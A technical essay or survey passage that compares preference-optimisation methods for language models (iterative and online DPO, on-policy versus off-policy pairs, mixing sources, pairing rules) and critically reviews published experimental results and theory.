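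Iterative DPO also needs a reference policy for each round. Keeping the SFT policy as the reference leaves the target unchanged, but using the latest policy changes it each round. Kim and colleagues point out that, with the latest policy as the reference, each perfectly solved round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again, so K rounds have the same effect as dividing β by K. In the three-response example, the best response, C, would have a probability of 66% after one round, 95% after two and 99% after three.

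### The first results

According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic and Meta were already collecting new human comparisons during RLHF, typically every week. For Llama 2, Meta started with 1.5 million public comparisons and added about 1.4 million of its own. Both companies used PPO, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) still described iterative DPO as largely under-explored.

Xiong and colleagues developed a version in which one response comes from the latest policy and the other from a variant of it, to make the comparison more informative. They report that their methods beat both DPO and RSO. However, their online method can get new labels from the true judge during training and RSO can't, so these results don't isolate the benefit of fresh responses.

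Guo and colleagues used the fully online loop to train the smallest PaLM 2 model, with a large PaLM 2 model as the judge. Human raters compared its outputs with those from offline training on human-labelled pairs.

| Task | Loss | Online won (%) | Offline won (%) | Tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | DPO | 63.7 | 7.7 | 28.6 |
| TL;DR | IPO | 64.8 | 3.7 | 31.5 |
| TL;DR | SLiC | 71.4 | 1.6 | 27.0 |
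| Helpful dialogue | DPO | 58.6 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| Harmless dialogue | DPO | 60.3 | 3.8 | 35.9 |

The online models wrote longer responses, but raters also preferred online DPO's TL;DR summaries to others of similar length. Offline DPO's win rate on TL;DR fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

These gaps reflect both new responses and new labels, and the quality of the labels mattered. With the large judge, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of automatic comparisons on TL;DR. It won only 47% with a small judge and 36% with a judge the same size as the policy, so fresh responses did not make up for a weak judge on this task. On helpful dialogue, with a somewhat larger policy, online DPO won 59% of comparisons even with the smallest judge. The noisier human labels in that dataset may have made offline DPO easier to beat.

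### Why fresh samples can be more informative

Kim and colleagues explain the advantage of online training with a theory of how coverage changes from round to round. They study policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big)$$

where φ is a list of numerical features of the response and θ contains the weights that training adjusts. The target optimal policy has weights θ\*, and the SFT policy starts at most a distance R away from them.

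Their measure of coverage compares how much the features vary under two policies. If a feature hardly varies among the sampled responses, comparing them gives little information about its weight. C(r) is the largest ratio of the target's variance to another policy's variance, over all directions and all policies within distance r of the target. It equals 1 when r is 0 and can grow exponentially with r.

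After a round with n pairs, leaving aside constants and logarithms, the new distance satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\approx\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

A policy closer to the target therefore produces more informative samples, which bring the next policy closer. Suppose that C(r) equals the theory's general upper limit, exp(2r), that the SFT policy starts at distance 3, and that each batch has size 100 on this simplified scale.

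| Batches completed | Distance from target | C for the next batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 56 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.3 |

If all five batches came from the SFT policy, C would stay at 403 and the final distance would be 0.90. Reaching 0.11 would take about 315 such batches. If the batches are smaller than 45, the formula no longer guarantees that the first round brings the policy any closer.

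To get within a distance ε of the target, the two approaches need roughly

$$n_{\text{SFT samples}} \gtrsim \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The first bound applies to any method that learns only from labelled pairs of SFT samples. Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 raises 1/ε² from 100 to 10,000 but only doubles log(1/ε), from 2.3 to 4.6. Here are the totals if R is 10 and C(R) is one million, again leaving out constants:

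| ε | Pairs needed, SFT samples only | Pairs needed, on-policy DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 million | 4.6 million |
| 0.01 | 10 billion | 6.9 million |
| 0.001 | 1 trillion | 100 million |

The last row shows a limit to what Kim and colleagues call an exponential separation. The logarithm applies only to the coverage term, so once R²/ε² is the larger term, on-policy DPO also needs 100 times as many pairs for each tenfold gain in precision. Its advantage then stays constant at C(R)/R², which is 10,000 in this example.

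The theory assumes that labels follow Bradley-Terry, that some θ gives the target exactly, and that each round finds the best policy for its batch. It also assumes that the target's responses vary in every feature, that C grows in a regular way, and that β is about 1/R. The bound for SFT samples is a worst case, proved using a one-prompt problem and an SFT policy chosen to match the target badly. A typical SFT policy may need far fewer pairs.

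I think the theory's most important assumption in practice is that every round brings new labels from the true preferences. If a reward model trained once on human labels judges every round instead, the theory describes only how quickly the policy learns that model's rankings, including the wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues also propose a method that removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which is calculated in advance so that its comparisons are informative about every feature. That calculation has to cover every possible prompt, so the method is theoretical for now.

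### Testing the theory

Kim and colleagues tested ordinary online DPO on TL;DR with a Pythia policy of about one billion parameters and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. On-policy DPO sampled new pairs in each of five rounds, while offline DPO made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO had clearly higher win rates and rewards, and offline DPO levelled off or declined after its first pass. But the on-policy model was also trained on five times as many different pairs. A third model, trained on five separate batches of pairs sampled from the SFT policy, would have shown how much of the gain came from sampling from the improved policy and how much from not repeating pairs.

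They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 started at 32.0%. Offline DPO raised it to 41.3% after three passes, while on-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its three rounds, overtaking the offline result in the second. The two methods scored similarly on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, with offline DPO 1.6 points ahead on TruthfulQA and on-policy DPO 0.8 points ahead on GSM8K.

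They also tested the warning about moving the reference policy, using REBEL, a method that fits reward differences directly and resets its reference each round. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the moving reference was still improving in the fifth round, at 44.1%. The decline fits the theory but is less than one point.

### How often do pairs need refreshing?

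The most direct evidence comes from Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how many updates they made before switching to the newest policy to generate responses. They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model scored the responses. The maths columns show accuracy in percent, and the chat columns show scores on two benchmarks of general requests, judged by GPT-4o.

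| New policy writes responses | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never (one-off sampling) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | Not reported | Not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

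On mathematics, drawing new pairs every 100 updates worked as well as drawing them at every update. On chat, a gap of 5 or 10 updates kept most of the benefit. More frequent refreshing seems to give higher scores on Arena-Hard, but with an older GPT-4 judge all three schedules scored between 59% and 61% on the same benchmark. These results agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that training still works with slightly stale pairs.

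In each comparison, the same verifier or reward model labelled the one-off pairs and the refreshed ones, so the labeller can't explain the gain. Repetition might explain some of it on chat. Lanchantin and colleagues used only 1,000 chat prompts for 1,500 updates, and every 32 updates covered the full set. A model with one-off pairs could therefore train on the same pair more than 40 times, although they chose the best checkpoint from each run, which may have come earlier. The gain was much smaller on maths, where the set was much larger.

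Another experiment suggests that some of the benefit of iterative DPO doesn't require new responses. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) relabelled HH pairs with a "golden" reward model and trained Pythia-2.8B on them. Offline DPO won an average of 63.3% of comparisons with the SFT policy's responses and the dataset's chosen responses. Iterative DPO, which labelled new samples using a separate preference model trained on the same pairs, won 72.7% after three rounds.

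They also tried keeping the original responses and softening their labels. If the preference model gave the chosen response a 70% chance of winning, the new loss blended that probability with the original label, which treats the win as certain. This raised the win rate to 68.0%, about half the improvement iterative DPO gave. The separate preference model therefore seems to matter as well as the fresh samples, as Swamy and colleagues' work would suggest.

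### Learning one judge's mistakes

The same preference model can make iterative DPO worse than offline training if enough of its training labels are wrong. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the original labels, iterative DPO still scored higher than offline DPO, at 54.4% against 49.1%. When they flipped 45%, offline DPO fell to 37.6%, but iterative DPO scored 19.3% after one round, 12.8% after two and 11.3% after three. A preference model trained on labels this noisy can turn random errors into consistent ones, and each new round then trains the policy on those errors again.

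A judge can also become less reliable as the policy changes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on pairs labelled by a small language model, using a loss that gives more weight to confident labels. Offline training consistently did better than online training, apparently because the policy's new responses became less like those the small model had learned to judge.

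Lanchantin and colleagues saw two signs of this problem with their chat reward model. Responses grew longer during online and periodic training because the reward model favoured length. Online training on chat alone also lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, even though it improved chat. Training on both tasks together, with the program still checking the maths answers, gave 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval. Kim and colleagues found no such loss of maths ability in their three rounds on UltraFeedback, so online DPO doesn't always cause it.

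### Loss of diversity

When pairs are sampled from the current policy, the data also becomes less varied if the policy does. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one dominates. On mathematics, it fell substantially in every online and periodic run. They saw no fall in the offline run, but they measured that run's entropy on responses from the starting model, so they could have missed one. Adding a term to the loss to keep entropy high did not reliably solve the problem.

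When responses become too similar, they may no longer provide a usable pair. A maths pair needs one correct and one incorrect answer, so Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip any prompt whose samples were all right or all wrong. In their combined training, they skipped roughly half of the maths prompts.

They also found that keeping the reference policy fixed increased the risk that maths responses would collapse to very short ones, especially when training moved quickly. This counts against Kim and colleagues' advice not to reset the reference, but the two groups had different aims. Concentrating probability on correct answers is less of a problem in maths than in chat, where the target policy is supposed to keep some variety.

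### The cost of sampling

Online DPO doesn't necessarily generate more text than RSO. RSO generates 64 responses per prompt, which would be enough for online DPO to use the same prompt 32 times. But RSO generates them all before training, while fully online DPO needs new responses and labels before each update. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 samples, to change their model's behaviour visibly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, offline DPO took 0.92 hours, the version with softened labels 1.55 hours and iterative DPO 2.67 hours.

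Periodic sampling reduces the waiting, because many machines can write responses for the next several updates at once. The waiting is harder to avoid for agents, whose responses can be long sequences of searches and other actions. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains a research agent, avoids online training for this reason. It samples several attempts at each task from its SFT model and trains with DPO on a fixed set of about 21,000 pairs.

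## When do pairs written by other models work better than the model's own?

A model that learns from its own samples is trained only on responses it already produces, at least occasionally. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* therefore describes online preference training as reshaping a model's behaviour more than broadening it. This is a problem for a weak model, because both responses in a pair may be poor, and the label then only shows which is less bad. In Kim and colleagues' theory, too, a policy far from its target learns little from its own samples. Better models could supply the missing responses, if the weak model can learn from text it would rarely write.

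*P²-DPO* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that pairs written by other models work better than the model's own. It measures how well preference pairs suit a model that takes both images and text, with large negative scores indicating that training will be difficult. An existing set of human-feedback pairs averaged −58.5, while two sets built from the model's own responses averaged 12.4 and 45.6. But these scores can't establish which source produces the better model.

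### One dataset, opposite results

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources on several models and got opposite results. They trained each model with DPO for two rounds and tried both sources in each round. The off-policy data were 61,135 pairs from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the current model wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. The PairRM preference model labelled both sets, so the labeller can't explain the differences.

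The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent, and the change in points after one more round on each source.

| Model | Previous round | Win rate | Change, off-policy pairs | Change, own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Off-policy | 27.7 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Own | 34.0 | +2.3 | +10.5 |
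| Zephyr-7B | None | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | Off-policy | 20.8 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Own | 13.7 | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | None | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | Off-policy | 6.0 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | Own | 4.2 | +1.5 | +1.3 |

In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from off-policy pairs as from its own, but after that round its own pairs were far better. Training on off-policy pairs and then on its own took it to 33.3%, compared with 22.2% for the reverse order and 19.2% for two rounds on its own pairs. Llama-3 always gained more from its own pairs. It had already been through RLHF at Meta, whereas the Zephyr and Phi-2 models had only had supervised fine-tuning.

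The Phi-2 results are much weaker evidence. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, and most of the differences for Phi-2 could be noise. Two other models that started with low scores also did better on off-policy pairs. In the first round, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 5.4% to 7.2% on off-policy pairs and fell to 4.9% on its own pairs. A second off-policy round added 2.0 points (the 3.9 printed in the paper is the gain over both rounds). The other model, Pythia-6.9B, never scored above 3%.

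Regardless of who wrote them, the off-policy pairs also had the advantage of being chosen from more responses. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, and its standard pairs match the one GPT-4 rated highest with one of the other three. Each of the model's own pairs was just two samples. Picking the best and worst of a larger batch of its samples might have made its pairs more useful, especially for the weaker models.

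### Diversity first, quality later

Sun and colleagues explain the results by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely produces responses that the judge would score highly, so it needs diverse pairs that show what the judge prefers. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, the model already roughly captures the judge's preferences and benefits more from high-quality responses. On this account, Llama-3 started in the second stage, Phi-2 stayed in the first, and Zephyr moved from the first to the second during its off-policy round.

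They built a control set for Zephyr to separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of which model wrote the responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and PairRM labelled them. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but one model wrote both responses, so they should be about as uniform as Zephyr's own pairs. They are also better than UltraFeedback's. In a sample of 805 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo gave a randomly selected Llama-3 response a 58.8% length-controlled win rate against UltraFeedback's chosen response.

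| Pairs used to train Zephyr | Change in first round | Change after an off-policy round |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Written by Llama-3 | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Written by Zephyr | +5.6 | +12.5 |

In the first round, the pairs from Llama-3 helped about as much as Zephyr's own, although they were off-policy and came from a much better model. So UltraFeedback's success can't be explained just by its responses coming from other models, or by their quality. The variety within its pairs is a reasonable explanation. In the second round, the Llama-3 pairs helped more than UltraFeedback's, which fits the idea that quality matters more later.

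That second comparison has a flaw. Sun and colleagues appear to have used the same UltraFeedback pairs in both off-policy rounds, so Zephyr had already trained on them by the second round, whereas the other two sets were new to it. When Zephyr trained on the UltraFeedback pairs for the first time after a round on its own samples, it gained 8.5 points, compared with 3.0 when the pairs were repeated. Llama-3 shows the same pattern, gaining 2.3 points from new UltraFeedback pairs and 0.1 from repeated ones. The three weakest models show it too, but the difference is about a point or less. Repetition might therefore explain much of what looks like a change of stage. UltraFeedback has two unused responses for each prompt, so the second off-policy round could easily have used new pairs.

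In the second round, when both sets of pairs were new, Zephyr's own pairs also beat the Llama-3 pairs by 4.0 points in length-corrected win rate. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a model's own samples have a particular benefit once the model is good enough. But without the length correction, the two trained models had almost the same win rate, 36.9% and 37.0%.

The evidence on diversity is indirect too. Sun and colleagues measured it by the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair, which varied widely for UltraFeedback and stayed close to zero for the other two sets. But two very different answers can have the same log-probability, and a long answer nearly always has a lower one than a short answer, so the measure may mostly reflect differences in length. The first off-policy round more than doubled the average length of Zephyr's answers, while training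 on Zephyr's own pairs increased it by about half. Zephyr may have learned from UltraFeedback partly to give fuller answers, which it would learn slowly from pairs of similar length.

### A test for choosing the source

The two-stage account would be more useful if developers could tell in advance which stage a model is in. Sun and colleagues propose this test:

1. The current model writes two responses to each of 2,000 prompts.
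2. PairRM compares each of them with each of the two off-policy responses to the same prompt.
3. If the model's own responses win more than half of the comparisons, train on its own pairs. Otherwise, use the off-policy pairs.

The test takes an estimated 3.2% as much computation as one pass of DPO training. Its justification starts from an ideal distribution in which a response's probability is proportional to exp(reward), with no reference policy. Under that distribution, the response the judge prefers is always the more probable of the two. The test is meant to determine whether the model or the off-policy source ranks responses more like this. If each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other's, the model ranks a pair correctly exactly when its own response wins, and the off-policy source ranks it correctly in all other cases. The test therefore only has to compare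 how often the judge prefers each source's responses.

Llama-3's responses won 62% of comparisons before training and 66–69% after one round. Phi-2's won 23–25%. Zephyr's won 40% at first and 66% after the off-policy round. (The paper's table gives the formula for the opposite share, but the scores only match the algorithm when read this way.)

For the five models trained with DPO, the test correctly identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases. Nine of those 14 cases involved the three weakest models, where the gap between sources was always under 2.5 points, but off-policy pairs always did better.

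The test failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. PairRM preferred Zephyr's responses in 58% of comparisons, so by the test, its own pairs should again have worked better, but off-policy pairs improved it by 8.5 points and its own by only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which had a length-controlled win rate of just 46% against UltraFeedback's when GPT-4 was the judge. The GPT-4 comparison was harder because it used only the chosen UltraFeedback responses, but the result also suggests that PairRM overrated a model trained on PairRM's own labels.

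The control set raises a more serious difficulty. Developers who used the same rule to choose between UltraFeedback and the Llama-3 pairs for Zephyr's first round would pick the Llama-3 pairs, because the judge prefers those responses, and would lose about 7 points. Sun and colleagues don't propose the test for this purpose, but the result shows that choosing the source with better responses doesn't always work. They also acknowledge that the same model can be in one stage relative to one dataset and in the other stage relative to another.

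Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with a SLiC loss and found the same general pattern. In the first round, Llama-3 had a higher win rate after training on its own pairs (31.1% against 28.9%), and Zephyr had a higher one after training on off-policy pairs (17.7% against 15.3%). But when Llama-3 trained on off-policy pairs and then on its own, its win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%, a drop of 16.2 points (the paper prints 11.9, measured from the original model). According to the test, Llama-3 should have switched to its own pairs at that point, because its responses were winning 66% of comparisons. Sun and colleagues suggest that the loss was responsible, because the same sequence with DPO reached 40.6%.

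### Does the task decide it?

Overall, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did about equally well when trained on UltraFeedback's responses and on its own. Li and Khashabi expected a model's own pairs to help with questions that have a right answer, and expected little difference between the sources on open-ended requests. They sorted the AlpacaEval prompts into 16 categories and compared the two versions of the model on four of them.

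| Category | Advantage of own pairs (points) |
|---|---|
| Coding | +7.0 |
| Mathematics | +5.7 |
| Creative writing | −2.9 |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 |

The results for maths and coding support the hypothesis, as do Yan and colleagues' experiments on maths problems. Differences in response length don't explain the pattern. The slight advantage of off-policy pairs on open-ended requests is less certain because the 805 prompts are spread over 16 categories. The average category has about 50 prompts, so a 3-point difference would come from one or two of them.

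This kind of split has a plausible explanation. A maths problem usually has one correct answer, and a capable model will often produce both right and wrong attempts at it, so its own samples include examples of its mistakes. A request for a story has many good answers, but samples from one model may all be similar. Other models can supply alternatives that it would not have produced.

### Half of each

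If the two sources have different strengths, combining them might give the benefits of both. Li and Khashabi's method, SIMPLEMIX, takes half of the pairs from each source and trains with ordinary DPO. The total number of pairs stays the same. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent. (HelpSteer2 is a second preference dataset, with responses from several models and some human writers.)

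| Starting model | Prompts | Before DPO | Off-policy pairs | Own pairs | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The mixture won every time and had the highest average on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 6.03 points over training on a single source, matches only the two Tülu rows. The average improvement is 3.0 points for Llama and 4.5 across both models. The paper also reports a lead of 3.05 points over HyPO and the mixed sampler of Shi and colleagues. This again matches the Tülu rows, and the average for both models is 2.4.

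Even with the smaller figures, the gain from mixing the two sources is large for such a simple method. With Llama and HelpSteer2, either source alone added less than a point, while half of each added nearly five. Other ratios did worse than an even split.

Li and Khashabi then tested whether the benefit came from variety. They tried to get more varied pairs from Llama, either by asking it for a different answer each time or by sampling at higher temperatures. Asking for different answers lowered the win rate to 21.4%, below the model's starting rate. Temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 gave 26.9%, 26.8% and 26.2%. The reward model scored all of these responses much lower than those in the mixture, so variety doesn't seem to help if it comes from worse answers. But the mixture was both more varied and better, so the experiment can't show how much variety and quality each contributed.

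In a separate test, Li and Khashabi kept between 10% and 50% of the UltraFeedback pairs, selected by one of four criteria, including the total reward of the two responses and how likely the starting model was to write them. Selecting by total reward gave the best results at every size except 50%. So within a set of off-policy pairs, choosing good responses was more useful than choosing those most like the model's own. Mixing the best 40% of UltraFeedback with an equal number of the model's own pairs also gave better results than the unfiltered mixture.

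### Starting strength is not enough

Sun and colleagues' results could be read to mean that weak models need other models' pairs and strong models need their own. Their first-round results can be compared with Li and Khashabi's, because both groups used UltraFeedback prompts and their models started from almost the same win rates on the same benchmark.

| Starting model | Tested by | Before DPO | Off-policy pairs | Own pairs |
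|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Sun and colleagues | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Li and Khashabi | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Sun and colleagues | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Li and Khashabi | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 |

A model's starting win rate doesn't determine which source of pairs works better. Zephyr did much better with off-policy pairs than with its own, while the Tülu model, which had nearly the same starting win rate, did slightly better with its own. The two Llama models gained about the same amount from off-policy pairs, but one gained 9.5 points from its own pairs and the other only 2.9.

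Different training settings probably explain part of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues set β at 0.01 and Li and Khashabi set it at 0.1, so Sun and colleagues' penalty for leaving the reference policy was ten times weaker. The labellers also differed in size. PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters, while Li and Khashabi's reward model has 27 billion. Li and Khashabi warn that they couldn't search all settings and that better tuning might have revealed a difference between the two sources.

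### Pairs from a weaker model

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report in *CROCO* that their method's gains require a model's own responses. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on pairs selected from 64 of its own responses to each prompt. They then repeated the training with responses from aya-3B, a smaller model, changing nothing else. They tested reading comprehension, knowledge and similar skills in seven languages. They trained on each language separately and on all seven jointly, which gives 14 comparisons.

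EuroLLM's own pairs did better in 10 of the 14 comparisons, but usually by less than a point. On average, its own pairs raised the score by 0.5 points and aya's raised it by 0.1. That lead shrinks to about 0.1 points without the Italian-only comparison, where the score on one knowledge test rose from 52.6 to 62.0. Joint training on all seven languages left the score on the same test at 52.4.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the origin of the responses matters, not their quality. The experiment can't support this, because aya's responses were also worse, with lower scores from the researchers' own reward model in every language. A test with a stronger model writing the responses, or with aya trained on EuroLLM's responses, could have separated the two explanations. They also ran the off-policy comparison only on tests with fairly definite answers, where Li and Khashabi would expect a model's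 own pairs to do better. On open-ended requests, EuroLLM trained on its own pairs won 54–58% of comparisons with the original model, but there is no corresponding result for aya's pairs.

### What public datasets add

A pair can also combine a response from the model being trained with one from another model. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe an open training recipe whose preference pairs compare the SFT model's responses with those of other models. They call these data on-policy, although only one response in such a pair comes from the model being trained. For their largest model (405 billion parameters), DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 30.4% to 49.8% but lowered accuracy on MATH from 63.4% to 59.9%. These figures reflect the whole preference stage, so they don't isolate the effect of the response source. Li and Khashabi cite *Tülu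 3* among the studies that found little benefit from on-policy training, but the finding they describe is a small gap between PPO and DPO, which differ in far more than their data.

The Tülu pairs are now a public dataset, TuluDPO, and *When Data is the Algorithm* compares it with four others on eight models. The table shows, for four of those models, how much DPO on each dataset changed the average score on 14 benchmarks.

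| Starting model | TuluDPO | ORPO | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Code-Preference-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.9 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| SmolLM-3-3B | +4.3 | −0.9 | +2.9 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +4.3 | +2.4 | +3.3 | +1.7 | +2.0 |

TuluDPO was the best of the five for all eight models. Only the Llama model is closely related to the model that wrote part of TuluDPO, with the same base model and fine-tuning data. The responses were off-policy for the other seven, so TuluDPO's lead can't depend on the trained model having written half of them. Size is one likely reason for the lead, since TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs, more than four times as many as the UltraFeedback set. It also covers a wide range of tasks.

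The code dataset complicates Li and Khashabi's division by task. It raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, from 57.9% to 70.7%, and Qwen's from 72.7% to 84.5%. Both gains were larger than those from TuluDPO. Off-policy pairs can therefore teach coding when they are about coding, so the advantage of a model's own pairs in Li and Khashabi's experiment may partly reflect how little the models could learn from UltraFeedback's coding pairs. Training on such narrow data also lowered Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%.

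The labels in these datasets are also noisy. In every dataset except the code one, a separate reward model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* uses this check, along with ratings of the prompts and responses, to build a smaller dataset called UltraMix from all five. The first version, 170,000 pairs filtered for quality, beat TuluDPO by only 0.2 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen. Adding 20,000 more pairs, mostly maths and code with some general questions and reasoning, raised the scores by a further 1.9 and 1.6 points. The final version beat TuluDPO on all eight models without using new responses from any of them.

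## Once responses are ranked, which two should be paired?

DPO and SLiC compare two responses at a time, so developers who have scored their responses still need a rule for choosing which two to pair. Swamy and colleagues paired the best of 25 samples with the worst, while RSO splits the eight responses it keeps into four pairs.

Suppose the SFT policy has written eight responses to a prompt, with rewards from 0 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5. Random pairing might give 3 over 2.5, 2 over 0, 3.5 over 0.5, and 1.5 over 1. A knockout tournament keeps these four pairs and adds 3 over 2 and 3.5 over 1.5 in the semi-finals, then 3.5 over 3 in the final. Other rules form a single pair, matching the best response with either the worst or a random one of the rest.

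| Pairing rule | Pairs | Average chosen reward | Average rejected reward | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Knockout tournament | 7 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Best against a random other | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Best against worst | 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

The DPO loss contains no reward scores, so at the start of training a win by 0.5 counts as much as a win by 3.5. Random pairing therefore pushes up the response with reward 1.5, because its opponent was worse, and pushes down the one with reward 2.5, because its opponent was better. The tournament partly corrects this, since the 1.5 response now has a win and a loss, which cancel out, and the best response has three wins. But the 2.5 response still has only its loss. Pairing the best response with the worst avoids these mistakes but ignores the other six.

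Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show why the extra appearances matter in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In their analysis, which treats each response separately, the size of a response's update depends partly on the error in the model's estimate of its win rate and partly on how often it appears in the data. Putting good responses into more pairs therefore strengthens their training signal. In practice, responses also affect one another. When they trained a model for one step on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely.

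### What a tournament adds

In Liu and colleagues' tests on TL;DR, a tournament raised the win rate measured by the proxy reward model in every setting, but the PaLM 2 judge's score clearly improved only with all 64 SFT samples. Because the proxy model also decided every match, a gain that appears only in its scores is weak evidence of better summaries.

A tournament of 64 responses is more useful than one of eight because its last seven matches are between responses that have each come first in a group of eight. Rejection sampling has already removed most of the weak responses, so a tournament has fewer left to eliminate.

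### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones?

Pan and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and from Open Assistant 2, a smaller public collection, and gathered five responses to each from existing datasets and Mistral models. A 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked the five responses. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on pairs drawn from different ranks. These are the model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent, averaged over three runs.

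| Chosen response | Rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Second worst | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Middle | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | Second best | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| Second best | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Middle | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Second worst | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response added up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of at most 2.9. Scores on AlpacaEval, MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and IFEval (a test of following exact instructions) all fell steadily as the rejected response improved. The effect is small, but it favours pairing the best response with the worst. Pan and colleagues say that the quality of the rejected response had no steady effect, which is true of Open Assistant 2 but not of UltraFeedback.

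Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. A further experiment on UltraFeedback separates them better. Better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant. Widening the gap with the chosen responses held fixed raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, even though the gap more than tripled in one case. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments by Khaki and colleagues (2024), in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

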